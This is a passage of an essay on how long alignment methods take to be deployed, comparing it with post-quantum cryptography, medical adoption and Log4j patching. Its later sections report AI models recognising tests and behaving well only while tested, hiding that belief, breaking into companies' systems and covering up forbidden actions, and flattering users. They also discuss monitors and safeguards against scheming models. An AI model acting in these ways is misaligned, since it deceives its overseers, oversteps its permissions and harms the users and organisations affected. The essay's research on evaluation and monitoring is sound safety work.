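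NIST will also retire the old algorithms in two stages. It will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, which means discouraging their use without forbidding it (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). If agencies meet these dates, the time from the call for candidates to full use will be 14 years for keys in important systems, 15 for signatures, and 19 for the rest.

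Use has grown faster than the official targets require, at least on the web. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, says 73 percent of human connections to its network now use quantum-resistant methods to agree on a key. But those connections still use the old cryptography to prove the website's identity, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) points out. Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026) describes the same division in commercial products, where quantum-resistant key exchange is already shipping but signatures lag behind.

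Part of the reason is that a few browser makers and large networks can change key agreement for most users without website owners doing anything, while new signatures require changes by the authorities that issue certificates, the browsers that check them and the makers of many devices. Signatures have also been less urgent, because an attacker can't use a forged signature to break into a connection that has already ended. For most signatures x is therefore close to zero, which makes them a better match for AI alignment than key agreement is, and they are also migrating more slowly.

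Some of the old cryptography may never disappear. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example, up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins. Many of their owners have lost their keys, so nobody can move those coins to a safer format. Downloaded copies of an open-weight AI model would pose a similar problem.

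### How the deadline moved

In 2019, the best estimate was that breaking 2,048-bit RSA encryption would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. By 2025, the estimate was just under 900,000 qubits running for less than a week. Żarski and colleagues note that today's machines have at most a few thousand. If the number of usable qubits doubled every year, this 22-fold reduction would bring forward the date when RSA could be broken by about four and a half years. For an organisation using Mosca's rule, that has the same effect as a migration that takes four and a half years longer.

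Estimates for other designs are lower still. *Brace for impact* (2025) cites a design that needs fewer than 100,000 qubits, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using a type of qubit that suppresses one kind of error. These figures depend on different assumptions about hardware, so they don't form a single trend. For more conventional hardware, Babbush and colleagues cut the estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography nearly 20-fold, to fewer than half a million qubits running for minutes. They withheld the details of the attack and published a cryptographic proof that they had it, so defenders could trust the warning without attackers learning the method.

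Governments and companies have responded by setting earlier migration dates. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, tracks targets in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep moving them earlier. Cloudflare (2026) attributes its earlier date to research that AI has accelerated. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. If they succeed, much of the original lag was due to how they had prioritized the work.

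The replacements are also still being tested. HAWK, a signature scheme, had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation when its designers withdrew it in July 2026. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found a serious weakness in HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Another candidate, SIKE, lasted until 2022, when researchers broke it without a quantum computer.

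At the end of November, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two of the finished standards. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that both standards remain secure against it. The attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical, but Anthropic said it lowers long-term confidence in this mathematics.

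Security officials therefore want systems in which engineers can quickly replace one algorithm with another. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that this agility, rather than faith in any one algorithm, has become the real measure of readiness. Engineers can also combine an old and a new method of key exchange so that an attacker has to break both. AI developers can combine safeguards too, but a model that is good at deception might use that skill to get past several of them.

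### Seventeen years in medicine

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. The figure comes largely from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), in which Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren added together estimates for successive stages rather than following a set of discoveries for 17 years.

Getting a study accepted, published and indexed took 1.4 years. The rest of the estimate comes from comparing how widely doctors used nine procedures with the dates of the trials that had established their value. Use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, it takes 50/3.2, or 15.6 years, to reach half of the eligible patients, which brings the total to 17 years.

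The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of 50 percent as the threshold. The same method gives about 8 years for a fifth of patients and more than 29 years for nine tenths, if use keeps growing at a steady rate. For an alignment method that every dangerous developer needs, 50 percent would be too low a threshold.

Other studies used different start and end points. *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) measured the time from the first description of a treatment to its first highly cited clinical study. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of cases ranged from 14 to 44. *Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021) examined five practices in cancer control and found an average of 15 years from publication to use by half of eligible people, with a range of 13 to 21.

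Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on the delay between medical research and its use in practice in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. They found that few were comparable, because they measured different things at different points. Medicine is slow to adopt research in many cases, but there is no single medical lag to apply to AI.

### Patching Log4j

Log4j is free software that keeps records for programs written in Java. In late 2021 a researcher found that an attacker could take over many of these programs by getting them to record a particular line of text. Log4j's volunteer developers learned of the flaw on 24 November and released a fix around 10 December, as the news became public. The first fix was incomplete, so they released further versions that month.

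Attacks began almost at once. On 17 December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal civilian agencies six days to deal with affected systems exposed to the internet. The security company Wiz and the consultancy EY found that organisations had patched an average of 45 percent of their vulnerable cloud resources ten days after the disclosure.

The security company Tenable found that the share of machines and other assets with the flaw fell from roughly 10 percent in December 2021 to 2.5 percent in October 2022, which left about a quarter of the vulnerable systems unpatched. If organisations had continued to patch at their earlier proportional rate, fewer than one in ten million would have been left. Tenable also found that 72 percent of organisations still had at least one vulnerable asset, and that some flaws had returned after a complete repair, for instance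 when someone installed an old version on a new machine.

The drop to 2.5 percent that Tenable reported shows how much the average risk fell, but its 72 percent figure would matter far more if a single vulnerable system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts replacing cryptography, which takes years, with fixing a software bug, which people patch once they discover it. That description of bugs fits the first weeks of the Log4j repair but is too optimistic about the end, because many organisations didn't know they used Log4j inside other companies' products.

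### Why some changes were faster

| Change | Who had to act | Visible harm | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant keys on the web | A few browser makers and large networks | None yet | Little |
| Quantum-resistant signatures | Certificate authorities, browsers, device makers | None yet | Mostly future deadlines |
| New medical procedures | Very many doctors and hospitals | Hard to notice | Usually little |
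| Log4j patch | Every organisation with affected software | Attacks within days | Emergency order for US agencies |
| Alignment method for frontier AI | A few developers | Possibly none before a catastrophe | Depends on future rules |

The number of adopters explains only part of the differences. Log4j had a huge number of users, yet repairs went quickly at first because the patch was free, the attacks were obvious, and an administrator could usually confirm the repair by checking a version number. The number of users mattered more later, when the remaining copies were hard to find. Web keys changed without much compulsion or any visible harm to prompt it, because the change cost little and a few companies controlled the updates.

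Medicine can also adopt new treatments quickly. On 16 June 2020, a British trial reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill Covid patients. The UK government approved its use across the National Health Service the same day. It helped that hospitals already stocked the drug, the harm from Covid was obvious, and one health service could advise nearly all of the hospitals.

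Frontier AI has some of these advantages. A few companies train the most capable models, and a company that runs its own model can replace it for every customer at once. A cheap method that was easy to check could spread through these companies much faster than a new procedure spreads through hospitals. But having few companies doesn't guarantee fast adoption, as the slow spread of defences against jailbreaks shows.

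Alignment is also harder to verify than anything else in the table. When Claude attacked HAWK, cryptographers could check the mathematics. AI might find flaws in alignment methods as quickly, which would shorten validation. But finding no flaw in a method with today's models is only weak evidence that it will work on stronger ones, so validation could still take up most of the lag, with adoption taking only weeks.

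### Why the precedents can't supply a number

Every interval depends on where the count begins and ends. The encryption lag is almost eight years if it ends with the first standards, and 14 to 19 years if it ends when US agencies meet their targets. It is already 48 years if the count begins with McEliece's work in 1978. Choosing the right interval for AI would require knowing how mature an alignment method will be when it is discovered and how many developers will need it.

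There are also too few cases to measure how much each cause matters. Cost, control, visible harm, compulsion and the number of adopters all differ between Log4j and medicine, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The two halves of the encryption migration make a cleaner comparison, but they still differ in cost, control and urgency. These cases aren't a random sample either. People remember Log4j because it was an emergency, and they repeat the 17-year figure because it is surprisingly long.

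The precedents are more useful for finding delays that an estimate has left out than for calculating an average lag, since an average of ten days and 17 years would be meaningless. For example, a forecast that ends when the leading companies install a method may leave out old copies that nobody can update. A forecast that starts with a published method may depend on the method surviving further attacks.

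## When implementation work is worth more than further discovery

Wentworth expects a good alignment method to spread within weeks. He has argued that at any time, developers could take the best alignment idea available, build it, run some basic tests and deploy it in about 18 months. He thinks the real figure is probably under six months and added the rest to allow for the planning fallacy. He concludes that as long as dangerous AI is more than 18 months away, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding of the problem, and that it makes little difference to this choice whether the danger is 10 or 100 years away.

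A commenter instead concluded from the same 18-month lag that, if the danger might be close, shortening the lag should itself be a priority. Paying engineers to build the best current idea into production models might waste money if the danger is decades away, but it could be very important if it isn't. Wentworth agreed that timing matters if there is a substantial chance of danger within about 18 months. When the commenter asked about a five-year implementation time, he said the chance of danger within about five years would then matter to him.

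They therefore disagree more about the facts than about the principle. When Wentworth wrote, most forecasters were very confident that the danger was more than 18 months away. That has changed. Amodei's warning about the internet covers the next six to twelve months, and some past techniques took years to deploy, so timing now matters by Wentworth's own test.

Even so, searching for a better idea can be the right choice. Suppose the best current idea has a 20 percent chance of working, and another year of research would produce one with a 50 percent chance. Either takes 18 months to implement, and the threshold date follows the earlier exponential example, with an average wait of five years. Implementing the current idea immediately succeeds 15 percent of the time, while searching for another year first succeeds 30 percent of the time. The current idea would be the better choice only if its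 chance of working were above 41 percent. If the threshold were one year away on average, that cutoff would fall to 18 percent, and implementing the current idea immediately would be slightly better.

This calculation treats the 18 months as fixed, as Wentworth does, but the commenter's best point is that they aren't. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is three years away. Researchers have 18 months to look for a better idea if implementation takes 18 months, and 30 months if it takes six. So even someone who cares only about finding the best method should want implementation to be fast. But the work that makes it fast has to happen during the period that Wentworth would reserve for better ideas.

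### What a saved month is worth

Shortening the lag by a month adds exactly as much slack as making the discovery a month sooner, so a long lag is not in itself a reason to prefer implementation work. The choice depends on how much time each kind of work would save with the same resources. A team that could either bring discovery forward by one month or shorten the lag by three should shorten the lag, whether the lag is one year or six. The easiest savings usually run out first, so the best plan probably includes both kinds of work.

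The length of the lag does change how much a saved month is worth. Suppose the time between discovery and threshold follows a bell curve with a mean of two years and a standard deviation of four. The method is in use in time if this period is longer than the lag, which has a probability of

P = Φ((2 − L)/4),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the value of saving time at the margin, in percentage points of success per year saved.

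| Implementation lag | Chance of success | Value of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 8.8 points per year |
| 3 years | 40% | 9.7 points per year |
| 6 years | 16% | 6.0 points per year |

Saving one month is worth about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5 points respectively. Saved time is worth most when the lag is two years, because the average case has no time to spare and a small saving can change the outcome in the most cases. With a much shorter lag, more cases succeed without the saving, and with a much longer one, more fail despite it. A lag can therefore raise or lower the value of saving time, and it does so equally for discovery and implementation work.

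A month saved on discovery is worth as much as a month off the lag only if the saving is the same in every case. Better research tools or more researchers usually speed up discovery by some percentage, which saves the most time when discovery takes longest. In the earlier exponential example, discovery takes an average of eight years, so research that is 1 percent faster saves about a month on average. But much of that saving occurs in cases where discovery takes decades and comes far too late. Where a little extra time would make the difference, discovery takes about three years on average, and the faster research saves less than two weeks. With a lag of 1.5 years, cutting the average discovery time by a month this way adds 0.18 percentage points to the chance of success, while cutting the lag by a month adds 0.48.

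Implementation work helps only if someone finds a method worth implementing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that anyone ever will, and the table applies if they do. With a three-year lag, saving a month then adds 0.4 points to the overall chance of success, the same as raising the chance of finding a method from 50 to 51 percent. But if the chance of finding a method is only 10 percent, saving a month adds just 0.08 points, while raising that chance by one percentage point still adds 0.4, as much as saving five months. People who doubt that anyone will find a method should therefore put more into discovery.

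A longer lag can make raising the chance of finding a method less valuable relative to saving time. If that chance is 50 percent and there is no lag, a one-percentage-point increase is worth almost two months of saved time. With a six-year lag, it is worth less than three weeks, because most methods would arrive too late to use. This effect depends on the bell curve; in the exponential example, the trade-off is the same at every lag.

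### Work that extra people can't speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, distinguishes between research that many people can do at once and serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. In his example, a project takes 1,000 person-years. A large team can divide 900 of them into five-year chunks, but the other 100 consist of four chunks that each take 25 years no matter how many people are available. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the project, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

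Soares expects theoretical work to be mostly serial. He thinks advances like general relativity needed someone to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, and that some fields have to wait for a new generation that can see the problem differently. Studying how existing models behave is easier to divide, since many people can observe them at once. He thinks that once researchers know how to align an AI in principle, a great many engineers could probably help with implementation in parallel.

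This is a good argument for putting discovery first. Companies close to the threshold will probably have enough money and staff to speed up engineering, but those can't make up for years of missing theory. One reader objected that researchers may need results from work that can be split among many people to learn which of the questions that must be answered in sequence are worth pursuing. Another thought the argument assumes that success requires a complete theory of alignment. Less rigorous, practical methods might be good enough to align AI at about the human level, which could then help align its successors.

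Parts of the implementation lag are serial too, such as waiting for the next generation of models, a pretraining run or a legislature. If serial time is the scarce resource, these parts should also start early, while ordinary engineering can wait.

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) considered what to do if almost no serial time is left. He imagined an AI company that expects by 2027 to have an AI that can replace its top researchers, and that won't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumed alignment research would produce no major breakthroughs, so the company would have to rely on better versions of existing tools.

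His highest priorities are mostly implementation work. They include monitoring models' reasoning and actions, preparing safeguards that would work even against a scheming model (one secretly pursuing its own aims), and protecting model weights from theft. He would accept twice the cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost for high-stakes ones, to keep models' written reasoning understandable. He guesses that testing whether monitors and safeguards work takes at least as much effort as inventing them. Some security measures might take a few years to develop, so a company would have to start on them before it felt a need for them.

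Hobbhahn wants fundamental research to continue, but he ranks it second because he thinks working out the fundamentals first is too risky when time is short. He hopes the first automated researchers will do the equivalent of 100 years of human safety research in less than a year. In this plan, implementation comes before most of the discovery, because people must be able to trust the automated researchers before relying on their results. The plan also requires those researchers to speed up the kind of thinking that Soares considers hardest to hurry. A reader added that the plan leaves almost everything to companies, and suggested preparing governments for an emergency as well.

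### Preparing for a method nobody has found

Work done before the discovery may be useless if it depends on one particular method. Suppose a project would save six months if developers use a certain method, and there is a 20 percent chance that they will. The expected saving is 1.2 months, so a more general project that saves two months whatever the method is worth more. The specialised project would be better only if the chance of developers using its method were greater than one in three.

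Whether preparation specialised to current models will be useful depends partly on how soon dangerous AI arrives. In the discussion of Wentworth's argument, one reader pointed out that tools for understanding transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, might fail completely on another type. Dangerous AI is more likely to resemble current models if it arrives soon, so specialised preparation is a better bet in that case. There would also be less time for other work.

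Sparse autoencoders show how a specialised investment can disappoint. These tools are meant to separate a model's internal activity into individual concepts that people can understand. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its team spent much of 2024 on them before deciding that they were useful but did not justify the field's level of investment. The post contrasts them with a much simpler tool that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misalignment in that model, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Researchers used just one pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in its internal activity linked to recognising tests. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this task, although the researchers'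 experience with models' internal activity helped with both methods.

Anthropic has since developed a tool that could be more widely useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstruction works only if the description contains enough information. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

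Developers must retrain the tool for each new model, but they can reuse the procedure. Anthropic has published the training code and finished versions for popular open models. The main weakness is that the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

Tests can be more reusable than tools, because researchers can use the same test to compare methods that work in different ways. In one design, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and then see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. They could use the same test to evaluate a probe, an AI auditor or a method that doesn't exist yet. They would have to repeat it with stronger models, though, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one a model developed by itself.

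Agreements can also stay useful after a method is replaced. Embedded evaluators can start evaluating a new method immediately, and a law that requires a result rather than a specific technique already covers it.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) offers an analogy from business. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, models a company that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait for better AI. Installing a system costs money that the company can't recover, and the system may benefit from only part of the later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly but makes the company better at using whatever it installs later.

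In a made-up example, a company can install an AI system now, wait a year, or run a pilot while it waits. Installation costs 10. Today's AI would earn 4 a year, and next year's will earn either 8 or 16, with equal probability. If the company waits, it will install the system only if it can earn 16, so waiting is worth half of 16 − 10, or 3. A pilot that costs 1 and makes the company 25 percent better at using AI would raise the 16 to 20, so the pilot is worth half of 20 − 10, minus its cost, or 4. Installing now is worth −2 if the system never improves and 6 if it benefits from all of next year's progress. Installing now is therefore better than the pilot only if the system captures more than three quarters of that progress.

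An AI developer might run a pilot by putting the best current alignment method into one production model, partly to learn how to install its successor. Tewari finds that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot, because what the company learns has to be worth more than the pilot costs. A developer should therefore choose pilots whose lessons apply to alignment methods in general, and design its training pipeline so that engineers can easily replace one method with another.

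Unlike an AI developer, Tewari's company has no competitors and can always install a system later. A developer that waits for a better method might cross the threshold before it has learned how to install one. This makes waiting less attractive than it is in the model, and strengthens the case for using the current method now if it provides at least some protection.

### If AI takes over the engineering

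AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so it will probably shorten the engineering stage of implementation first. Suppose an 18-month lag consists of six months of engineering, eight of validation and four of adoption, one after another. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the lag falls by 30 percent, to 12.6 months, and even instant engineering would leave a lag of 12 months.

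The same AI may also bring the threshold closer. In the exponential example, the shorter lag alone would raise the success factor from 0.74 to 0.81. If AI also halved the average time to the threshold, the factor would fall to 0.66, so developers would be more likely to run out of time than before, even though they were implementing methods faster.

Some testing has become faster too. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks by January 2027 that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who search for them in return for rewards. It was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared the system with reward programmes it ran between April and September on its biological weapons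 classifiers.

Work on jailbreaks suits automation because it is fairly easy to check whether an attack has produced a forbidden answer. Misalignment is harder to recognise. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. AI can write and run many such tests at little expense, but Anthropic learned it needed this one only after the incidents. The company also found no single root cause, and says it is still difficult to reliably identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

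Adoption may not speed up much either. AI could help a competitor fit a published method into its own training pipeline within days, but the competitor's managers would still have to accept any alignment tax. If AI shortens engineering but not the other stages, hiring more engineers to prepare production code will soon save very little time. People who want to shorten the lag should then concentrate on gathering better evidence that a method works and getting reluctant developers to use it.

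### Is implementation neglected?

Saving a month should be easier in an area that few people have worked on, so it helps to know how researchers divide their time. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) seems to answer this. It examined 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' safety research dealt with risks that appear after deployment.

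But that review can't show whether implementation work is neglected. It counts research as "deployment" if it studies harm to users and society once a product is on sale, such as misinformation, bad medical advice or copyright violations. The other 96 percent includes alignment, interpretability and benchmarking, so much of the validation work needed for an alignment method would count as research before deployment. Papers are also a poor measure of production engineering, which companies often don't publish.

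The AI Disclosures Project mentions a more relevant case. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later admitted that it had no specific tests for this before deployment. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work had not "yet become part of the deployment process". Tests based on that research might have caught the problem, although the research may not have been ready to use.

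Monitoring was another neglected area, at least at the beginning of 2025, when Hobbhahn wrote that simple monitors cost very little to run but nobody had tried very hard to make them work in practice. Google has since put probes into Gemini, and Anthropic now uses monitors that read its models' internal activity, so the cheapest improvements may already be in use. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people work on implementation across the industry.

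### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, used to concentrate on the long-term goal of understanding neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

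Lindsey's first reason is the decline in monitorability that AISI measured. Anthropic and OpenAI have also found signs of it in their own models, which makes monitors of internal activity more urgent. The second is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time, a natural question for interpretability researchers. The third is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are making good progress.

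These reasons don't depend on a forecast that dangerous AI is 18 months away. Anthropic has problems now that its interpretability researchers can help with, and what they learn from real incidents may also improve their tools. The shift from discovery to implementation is only partial, because building a new kind of monitor is partly discovery and the team continues basic research on how models think and how training affects their behaviour. Lindsey says the new monitoring tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

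Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier. Its team was disappointed with progress towards complete understanding, and newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests. The team especially values work that would be useful in two to five years, because it thinks short timelines are the most important to influence. But it would favour research with quick feedback even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because without feedback, researchers can easily fool themselves about their progress. It argues that an additional researcher would usually achieve more on practical problems, but it doesn't want the more ambitious work to stop.

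One critic replied that this way of choosing projects discourages major discoveries. Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics, and would have had an even harder time if he had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. Another researcher answered that most progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right, because a field can benefit from a few people who follow their curiosity even if most work on practical problems. But if nearly every large team shifts to practical work at once, the next researcher to join the field might achieve more by working on the ambitious goal.

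That goal may also be more achievable than it seemed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks hopelessly tangle unrelated concepts together. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition model. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

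Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what individual neurons respond to is much less than knowing what a model will do. But if the hypothesis is right, a year of research on complete understanding would achieve more than Anthropic's past experience suggests. The team's continuing basic research would make it easier to move people back.
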